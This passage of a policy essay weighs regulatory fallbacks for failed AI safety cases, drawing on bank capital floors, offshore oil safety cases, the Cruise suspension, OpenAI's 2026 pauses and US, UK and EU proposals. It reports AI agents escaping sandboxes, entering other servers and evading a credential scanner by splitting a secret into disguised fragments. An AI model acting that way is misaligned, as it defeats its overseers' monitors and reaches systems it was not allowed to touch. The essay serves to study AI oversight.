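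The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, an earlier version of the text, has the supervisor presume that the surcharge applies in the middle zone, though the bank may try to prove that its model is sound. The bank has to document every exception, since the cause could be misreported positions from a foreign office, a model that is too coarse, or unusual market movements. The Committee's distinction between problems that call for a surcharge and those that may call for a ban is more useful for AI than the multipliers. It considers a surcharge appropriate for a problem that the bank can correct, but if the basic integrity of the model is in serious doubt, the supervisor should consider banning its use.

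### A floor under every model

Add-ons and multipliers depend on somebody noticing that a model is wrong, whereas a floor applies to every bank that uses its own models, including those whose models have passed every test.

Banks calculate their capital requirements from risk-weighted assets, the value of their loans and other assets after multiplying each by a weight for its riskiness. Total capital must be at least 8 per cent of the result. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the output floor with this formula:

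risk-weighted assets = the higher of (modelled total) and (0.725 × standardised total)

The first bank in the table below is the Committee's own example. The second is identical except that its models give more conservative estimates for the largest class of loans.

| | First bank's own figures | Second bank's own figures | Standardised figures for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan class A | 45 | 75 | 80 |
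| Loan class B | 5 | 5 | 32 |
| Everything else | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 76 | 106 | 140 |
| 72.5% of standardised total | 101.5 | 101.5 | |
| Figure the bank must use | 101.5 | 106 | |

The floor raises the first bank's minimum capital by about a third, from 6.1 to 8.1, but has no effect on the second bank's. Yet both banks' models put loan class B at less than a sixth of its standardised figure, which could be a serious mistake. The floor doesn't correct for this at the second bank because it applies only to the total, where the bank's cautious estimate for class A offsets its low estimate for class B.

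A floor is also a poor way to correct a particular defect, because it limits how optimistic a model can be overall but does not correct errors within that limit. If insurers had the same floor, Corvin's would be 72.5 per cent of €560 million, or €406 million, which would have supplied €6 million of the missing €60 million.

The floor was introduced because banks' models produced suspiciously different results. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) cites the Basel Committee's finding of a "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights. To soften the change, the Basel Committee planned to raise the floor in steps, from 50 per cent in 2023 to 72.5 per cent in 2028. During these years, supervisors could also limit the increase in a bank's risk-weighted assets to 25 per cent. With that limit, the first bank in the table would have used 95 instead of 101.5.

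Even so, the output floor is losing support. The largest American banks currently calculate their capital requirements both ways and must meet the stricter one, but a 2026 proposal would end the modelled calculation (Holland & Knight, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*). Because the US has rejected the output floor, the EU faces difficult decisions about its own, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026). Of the EU's options, making the temporary relief permanent would cut requirements most by 2033, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026).

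### What could serve as capital in AI

Capital is an unusually convenient safety margin because it can cover any loss. If Corvin adds €60 million for floods and then a storm hits, it can spend that money on storm claims. AI safeguards are much more specific. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't stop an agent from escaping.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) is one detailed attempt to adapt the idea. The paper covers systems that developers use internally and proposes three scores. A bad result on any of them leads to tighter controls.

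Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An A of 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far, and an R of 1 matches the most widely deployed. The regulator uses the upper end of its estimates for A and R, so a developer that discloses little gets a worse score.

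Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = the sum of h × ι × α over all testers

Here h is the number of hours a tester spent, ι (iota) is the tester's independence and α (alpha) is the tester's access to the model. Mehta suggests setting α to 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those who can only query it at a higher rate than ordinary customers, and 0.2 for those with ordinary access. These values are placeholders that nobody has calibrated.

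The alignment robustness score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks. Mehta does not give a formula for combining the test results.

In the paper's worked example, a developer uses "Model X", which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, as a research agent for about 400 employees. The best estimates for autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, and the upper estimates are 0.85 and 0.25. With the upper estimates, Model X scores 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts it in the strictest tier, where scores start at 5 × 10²⁵. With the best estimates, it would have scored 3.15 × 10²⁵ and stayed out of that tier.

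The model has had 1,680 hours of testing, but most of them count for little:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000 weighted hours. Model X also scores 0.62 on robustness, below the minimum of 0.75, because it behaves less reliably on long tasks. The developer must therefore restrict the model's network access to an approved list and stop it from writing code into the pipeline that feeds other systems until an independent audit is complete. The developer may not give the model more users or tools, and must pay for an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the tier.

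This is a graded response, and the controls are sensible. The weights also reward openness. The institute would need 1,030 more hours to supply the missing 412 weighted hours with its present access, but only 412 if it could examine the model's internals. However, the developer's own team could supply them by working about 1,370 more hours. More seriously, an hour counts the same whether the testers find nothing or discover a disastrous flaw. Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model is not always safer, and proposes giving less weight to hours in which testers repeat one another's work.

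The reach factor is the greatest difficulty for Tarn. A model in a perfect sandbox would have a reach of almost zero and so an ECAR of almost zero, which is why Mehta sets a small minimum for highly capable models. But the low figure assumes that the sandbox works. If Model X could reach the open internet, its reach might be close to 1, and its score using the best estimate of autonomy would be 2.1 × 10²⁶, nearly seven times the original. Tarn's score would have relied on the same containment claim as its safety case, so it would have been reassuring until the agent escaped.

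Mehta would handle an escape through a separate reporting system rather than through the scores. In that system, expert groups independent of the developer have plans ready for isolating a network or revoking access. A dangerous test result could also trigger tighter controls immediately, even if the averages had not changed.

Mehta acknowledges weaknesses in the paper's comparison with banking. Nobody can audit a model's capability the way an accountant audits a balance sheet, and AI changes within weeks or months, while the credit cycle takes years. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but there is no equivalent rescue once a misaligned system has spread. Mehta also admits that the scores could be estimates based on other estimates and create false assurance. He proposes a voluntary pilot with simulated incidents to test and recalibrate the scores, and the thresholds are only illustrative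 until someone runs one.

In July 2026, a former bank trader proposed on an online forum that developers hold actual capital reserves against misalignment. The reserve would be 1 to 3 per cent of revenue for narrow models with mostly provable outputs, and could exceed 35 per cent for highly capable models whose reasoning nobody can verify. A reader objected that people who worry about AI safety mainly fear extinction, which is not a financial risk. The trader agreed that such harms matter more, but said a financial cost is one of the few things policymakers can control.

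The objection seems right to me about irreversible harm. A reserve could compensate the company whose servers Tarn's agent entered, but it could not undo a pandemic. A large reserve might still discourage developers from building dangerous models, but it would then act as a tax on risk rather than absorbing the loss as a bank's capital does.

### When the defect has no known size

Some defects in an AI safety case do allow a proper margin. Suppose Tarn's case assumes that its monitoring software misses 1 per cent of harmful commands, and an audit finds that it misses 3 per cent. Tarn could add a second monitor that catches two-thirds of the commands the first one misses, which would bring the overall miss rate back to 1 per cent. This works like Corvin's add-on, because the regulator knows the size of the defect and can check the size of the correction. Tarn would have to test the second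 monitor on commands that got past the first, since two similar monitors may well miss the same ones.

When a containment claim is refuted, by contrast, nobody knows how many other escape routes exist or what a more capable agent would do with them. To calculate an add-on, the supervisor needs a corrected model or some other estimate of the true figure, and Tarn has no corrected containment claim yet. Comparing Tarn with similar companies, the British authority's last resort, would hardly help, because there are few of them and they may use the same faulty isolation software. In the Basel Committee's terms, the basic integrity of the assessment is in doubt.

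Without an estimate of the danger, the regulator would have no reason to stop adding restrictions at any particular point. It could take away the agents' network access, then most of their tools, then their ability to act without approval, and eventually the agents would be too restricted to do useful work. A safety margin suits Tarn's product better. While someone repeats the capability tests, Tarn could block a wider range of biological questions than its safety case requires, and the regulator could check before morning that the block works.

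## No valid case, no operation

If nobody can tell how many restrictions would make Tarn's agents safe, the regulator can switch them off until Tarn has a new safety case. Offshore oil companies already work under such a rule. A company without an accepted safety case may not run its platform, and it has no cruder standard to fall back on.

The argument for stopping starts from how little the regulator knows. Suppose that six months without the agents would cost Tarn and its customers $300 million, and that an agent out of control could do $1 trillion of damage. On average, stopping is worthwhile if

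p × L > C

where p is the chance of the disaster during those six months, L is the loss and C is the cost of stopping. With these figures, p only has to exceed 0.03 per cent, or about one in 3,300. Nobody can reliably measure such a small probability for a frontier model. The safety case was supposed to show that the risk was low enough, and the safety case has just failed.

Stopping safe agents is also a less serious mistake than letting dangerous ones run. Tarn would lose some money, but the regulator could let the agents restart as soon as someone discovered the mistake. The harm from running dangerous agents may be permanent.

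Keeping the agents switched off is also the only fallback that anyone can write today, because a regulator can require it without knowing whether other measures are enough. A regulator would have to know that isolated machines and approved commands are enough before it could require those instead.

However, the same calculation would justify banning almost any product if someone imagined a large enough loss. The rule makes sense only for systems with a credible route to irreversible harm. Tarn's agents qualify because one of them has already broken into another company's servers. Tarn's commercial product would qualify if the repeated capability tests gave worse results.

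### Permission to operate offshore

Britain adopted its offshore rule after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Under the 2015 regulations, the operator of a production platform must submit a safety case at least six months before it wants to start operating and may not start until the regulator has accepted the case. For a mobile drilling rig, the period is three months. The operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and get a revised case accepted before it makes a material change. The regulator can direct the operator to revise the case.

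These steps are too slow for an emergency, so British inspectors can also issue a prohibition notice when they believe that an activity carries a risk of serious injury. The notice can take effect immediately. The company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, but the ban stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, can also withdraw its acceptance of a safety case. Under the 2009 regulations, which the government has since revised, NOPSEMA has 90 days to decide on a new case or tell the operator that it needs longer. Before rejecting a case, it must give the operator a reasonable chance to amend it. It may later request a revision, and the operator can object in writing.

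NOPSEMA may withdraw its acceptance of a safety case if the operator has broken safety law, failed to submit a required revision, or submitted one that NOPSEMA rejected. It must first give at least 30 days' written notice and consider anything the operator has done to fix the problem. The operator can challenge the decision in the Federal Court, but the court examines whether the decision was lawful, not whether the platform is safe. Australian inspectors can prohibit an immediately dangerous activity without waiting for the notice period to end.

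An AI regulator would need both powers. Thirty days' notice is reasonable for a developer that has let its safety case go out of date, but Tarn's agents might escape again tomorrow. The regulator would ban them immediately, then use the slower procedure to decide whether to withdraw acceptance of the safety case. The ban would have to stay in force during an appeal, or Tarn could keep its agents running just by appealing.

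Engineers know how to shut down an oil platform safely, but it is less certain that shutting down a model makes it safe. After Tarn switches its agents off, the model remains as a file on a disk, which someone could steal. And if the escaped agent left a copy of itself on the other company's servers, an order to Tarn would not stop that copy.

### Suspending part of a permit

A regulator can also stop the dangerous part of an operation and leave the rest running, as California did with the robotaxi company Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

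On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to offer driverless rides and to test cars without a driver. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over. The department told Cruise what it would have to do to apply for reinstatement.

The department's main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first not shown it the footage of the car dragging the woman, but Cruise disputed this account. Tarn's regulator might also face both a technical failure and a reason to doubt the company's word.

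The department let Cruise continue supervised testing, which gave the company a way to collect the evidence it would need to get its permits back. Under a complete ban, a developer may be unable to show that a repair works, because doing so requires running the repaired system. Cruise nevertheless stopped its driverless cars across the United States two days later and paused supervised driving in November. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A partial suspension may still be very expensive if customers and investors lose confidence.

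The equivalent for Tarn would be to ban its agents but allow supervised tests on isolated machines. But a safety driver can see the road and brake in about a second, while an engineer supervising an agent may have to judge hundreds of commands, some of which look harmless on their own. In a case OpenAI described in July 2026, a scanner blocked a model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running.

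### What OpenAI's own pauses involved

OpenAI halted parts of its work several times between July and September 2026. These pauses are useful evidence of what a stop involves for a frontier developer, although no regulator ordered them.

The first reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July. In early August, OpenAI also concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

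The table draws on that post and two later OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack | A limited route reopened "fairly quickly", but some work took longer | OpenAI checked each workload separately |
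| Internal Astra work below the new security standard | OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability | From 7 August; many workloads were still paused on 18 August | The work had to move to an environment that met the standard |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The attack and the early results from Astra | Two weeks | OpenAI strengthened and attacked its own research environments, and extended monitoring |
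| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same two developments | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements had to be in place |

The Astra pause came closest to the offshore rule, because OpenAI stopped the work without first proving the model was dangerous. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that finding, the work would have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

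OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards, and estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company moved safety and alignment research to the secure environments first. A regulator should probably require the same order, since the developer needs that research to repair its safety case.

OpenAI also adopted a small-scale version of the offshore rule for its monitoring. If a top-priority alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so an engineer who wants to continue has to show that it is safe.

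The restart is the weakest part of the record. OpenAI wrote the August conditions for it and decided for itself that it had met them. Even so, it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after a series of incidents. In one, according to InfoCom, an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task.

OpenAI used a better test for restarting after an earlier pause. Before restoring access to its long-running model, it replayed a small set of real tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing each time, so a good result could be luck. Tarn's regulator could ask for a similar test with many repetitions and an outside judge.

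These pauses affected research, training and internal use. They provide much less evidence about the harder decision to withdraw a product that customers already rely on.

### What the proposals of autumn 2026 would halt

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a distant aim because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

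Under these guidelines, several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, lists a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the affected training would pause automatically. One manager's doubt could therefore halt a training run, and a missed alert would halt it without any proof. But everyone with a veto works for the developer, and halting training would not take Tarn's existing product off the market.

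The House of Commons committee's report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, recommends giving such decisions to a new public regulator. According to a summary by SCL, the British technology law society, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks cannot be controlled. It could also require independent verification of a developer's safety claims. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

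The committee comes closest to the offshore approach. It wants developers of designated high-risk systems to support their claims with evidence and ministers to decide how much risk society should accept. On the night of the escape, the regulator could pause Tarn's tests and suspend the agents. But "cannot be controlled" is not a measurable threshold, so Tarn could argue that it had closed the hole and regained control. Legislators would have to say whether the regulator needs evidence of danger or can act because Tarn lacks a valid safety case.

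Anthropic's draft bill, which it showed to members of Congress in October, sets a much higher bar. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report based on Politico's account of the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a foreseeable and imminent danger that over 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or that the damage would exceed $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

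The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend its development, release or internal use. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. If the assessment took three months, as the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case did, the 72 hours would add little to the delay.

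Under the draft, Tarn's agents would probably keep running. The escape is the type of event the draft covers, but one hour on another company's servers hardly proves an imminent risk of 50 serious injuries. The government would have to show that the agents were dangerous, whereas an offshore company has to show that its platform is safe. The draft would therefore let the government stop a developer in an extreme emergency, but not merely because its safety case had failed.

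The bill would also apply to few companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind it covers only developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

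There is a good argument for involving a judge, because a government that can stop any model without stating a standard could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of American export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, says the government's move abruptly created a licensing regime in practice, and concludes that Congress urgently needs to pass a proper framework. A judge could review an order soon after it took effect, as a British tribunal can, without the government having to prove an imminent disaster first.

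### What has changed since October

The number of proposals has grown faster than regulators' power to stop a model. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The European Commission can already order a developer to restrict or recall a model.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea eight days later and asked other developers to join them, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The proposal would stop a developer from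 building a more capable model until it had proved that its monitoring worked, but would not necessarily apply to an existing model whose safety case had failed.

The British government seems unlikely to adopt the committee's stopping powers soon. In September, it rejected a "kill switch" for emergencies, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the committee reported, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four international safeguards: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. Human control would include the ability to intervene, but IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* mentions no power for a regulator to order a stop. Burnham hopes for an international agreement in November 2027.

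### What a stop would cost

A stop may harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a hospital uses Tarn's product to decide which patients a doctor should see first. If the product disappears overnight, some patients may wait too long. The regulator has to count that harm as part of C, and for a widely used model it could be large enough to change the answer.

The regulator could reduce it by barring new customers immediately and giving existing ones a few weeks to switch. It could also let Tarn go back to an older model, if the older model's safety case does not rest on the same false premise. Tarn could design its systems to stop safely mid-task. Under OpenAI's plan for Astra, when the monitor paused a task in ChatGPT, the user might be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task would stop, which could leave work half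 finished.

Customers become more dependent on a product the longer it is on sale, so a stop is least disruptive before release. For some models, a stop works only before release. The Commons committee heard that developers cannot reliably recall a model once people have copied and distributed it widely. If a regulator withdrew its acceptance of the model's safety case at that point, it could do little to stop people using the model.

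Halting a model can also take a useful tool away from people defending against attacks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a limited "defenders window" in which frontier models can help strengthen important systems before powerful attack tools become widespread. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which makes OpenAI's case for mandatory national rules, uses this idea to urge governments to act quickly. Defenders do need the help. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

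OpenAI restricted access to Astra. A small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work at first, and other defenders would follow. A regulator could make a similar exception for vetted defenders. That exception works well if the danger is misuse by criminals. It helps much less if the model may act against its instructions, because an agent can escape from a trustworthy user's computer too. The regulator should allow Tarn's agents to do defensive work only under containment that does not depend on the failed claim.

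The most difficult objection is that a stop may let a less careful developer take the lead. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause. Yet Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident. Leading developers can evidently tolerate a delay of a few weeks. The objection is stronger against a year-long stop, especially if a rival abroad used the time to build a more capable model with weaker safeguards.

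Lehane wants countries to agree on when development should slow or stop. The Commons committee agrees that international cooperation is needed but says it must not delay domestic safeguards. A country can require foreign developers to get a safety case accepted before they sell there, so that its own companies do not lose local customers to rivals without one. But it cannot stop those developers from training and using their models in their own countries, and an agent that escaped there could still reach servers anywhere in the world.

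## Hold the developer to its own framework

Under most current AI law, a developer whose safety case fails can keep its model running. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and can fine those that break it. None of the three has a fixed standard that applies when a framework proves inadequate.

A framework is a company's general policy on how it tests its models, when it treats one as dangerous and what it does next, whereas a safety case covers one system. If Tarn had promised in its framework to write a safety case for every model, it would have kept that promise even though the safety case was wrong.

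### Why wait before fixing a standard

Nobody yet knows what a good fallback standard for frontier AI would contain, and a bad one might stay in force for years. Legislators who wrote one in early 2026 could easily have built it around sandboxing, months before the attack on Hugging Face exposed its limits. A developer whose safety case failed in August would then have had to rely on a precaution that had just failed elsewhere.

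*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November, makes the fullest argument for waiting. Policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they delay, they leave society exposed to real risks. Models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission.

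*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, proposes a "trust but verify" approach in which regulation produces evidence. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Officials then check the companies' claims.

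From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of safety incidents every year, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. The Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the legal definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating. After a few years, legislators could use the summaries to see which safeguards keep failing and write a standard that addresses those failures.

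Enforcement is also simpler. A company can hardly call a rule unworkable if it wrote the rule, and the Attorney General can prove that Tarn broke a promise to monitor an agent without knowing how to contain it.

Singer and colleagues want California to go beyond its law by building its capacity to test models, making sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the thirteen writers has since moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

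The argument is convincing about a permanent standard but much less so about a temporary one. California could collect all the same evidence while requiring a crude precaution, such as isolated machines, from the few developers whose own assessments had failed. It would also gain evidence if the precaution proved useless.

### What four state measures require

California's SB 53, already in force, applies in full to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and the risks from its own internal use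 of models.

The Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer has no framework or ignores the one it has. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains to laboratory staff that the framework's commitments are therefore legally binding. But a developer whose framework is merely weak will probably avoid a penalty. The Attorney General could object if the framework left out one of the ten subjects, but cannot reject one that covers all ten and promises very little. The law provides for court orders to protect employees who report dangers, but not for orders to stop a model.

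New York weakened its RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The signed version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, and required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she had agreed changes with the legislature before signing it. The amended act contains neither the ban nor the audit requirement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation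 and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

This history gives some support to the argument for waiting, since New York tried to write a substantive standard and the governor found it too vague. But a ban on "unreasonable" risk is not a fixed standard, because somebody has to judge what is reasonable. A rule requiring agents to run on isolated machines would not have been vague in that way, though it would have been open to other objections.

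The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects as in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and developers will fund the office. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's supporters list this funding among its advantages over California's law. The office can write rules, so it may be able to define how much detail is enough. It probably could not prescribe safeguards, because the additional requirements the act mentions all concern reporting and publication.

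New York also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only matters such as the company's name, owners and contact details, so the requirement is not equivalent to a licence. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Illinois was the third state to pass an AI safety law and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2028 and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend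 on the audit's result.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor does not decide whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A bad report has no automatic consequence, although the Attorney General could use it to bring a case.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney drafted it in 2025, would have the Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI developers against standards those bodies had written. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would have a defence if sued for injury or damage caused by its model. A developer that lost its certificate would lose that defence and be subject to ordinary liability law. This is a real fallback because that law already exists and applies to everyone.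 But it mainly settles who pays after an accident, and a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe could not compensate the victims.

| Measure | Duty | Enforcer | Penalty | Who may judge the framework's substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Publish and follow a framework | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | Nobody |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a detailed framework | Attorney General, with a new office for rules and disclosure statements | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Nobody, though the office may define the detail required |
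| SB 315, main duties from January 2028 | Publish and follow a framework, and pay for an annual audit | Attorney General, with the emergency management agency for disclosure statements | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Nobody, though the auditor assesses compliance and internal controls |
| SB 813, 2025 draft | None, because certification is voluntary | Private bodies licensed by the Attorney General | Loss of the certificate and the legal defence | The certifying body |

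A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company these framework laws cover. A developer could treat that as a cost of doing business, especially if following its framework would delay an important release.

### How much the frameworks promise

A law that holds developers to their own frameworks can be no stricter than those frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of them for SaferAI, a research organisation. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

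A high-risk industry with decades of practice is a demanding comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together scored 75 per cent and the median company scored 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, although companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to involve their internal auditors or appoint a risk officer.

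The wording matters more for enforcement than the scores do. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Several also judged risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. It would be hard to prove in court that a company had broken promises like these.

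The grades are limited evidence. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and their scoring involved judgement. A company may also do more or less than it promises. Several developers have since revised their frameworks, so the individual scores are out of date. Still, the study shows that outsiders can compare frameworks criterion by criterion, which the state laws do not require any official to do.

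### The parts of a fallback in European law

The EU AI Act gives officials more power than any of the American laws, and four of its provisions could serve as parts of a fallback.

Articles 51 and 52 set a conservative default. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. This threshold is a tenth of the American one. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the presumption stands and the stricter duties apply. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that a large model is dangerous, but the presumption only determines which duties apply and doesn't prescribe safeguards.

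Those duties are in Article 55. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, but Meta declined. Under Article 55(2), a developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

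The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, suggest that such a developer compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to test its models. The code has thus become a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Parts of it are close to a fixed standard. The code treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat. A signatory must at least protect its models against insiders and against outsiders who do not work for a state, whereas California only asks developers to describe their security.

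Article 56(9) lets the Commission write common rules for all developers, which is the nearest thing in AI law to an insurer's standard formula. The Commission may use it only if no code could be finished in time or if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, finds the code inadequate. The Commission judged the present code adequate in August 2025. While that judgment stands, the Commission cannot use Article 56(9) to prepare a fixed standard for a developer whose own measures have failed.

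Finally, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a systemic risk requires an official evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, a recall does not require this and only has to be necessary and appropriate. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. They could work much like Corvin's repair plan.

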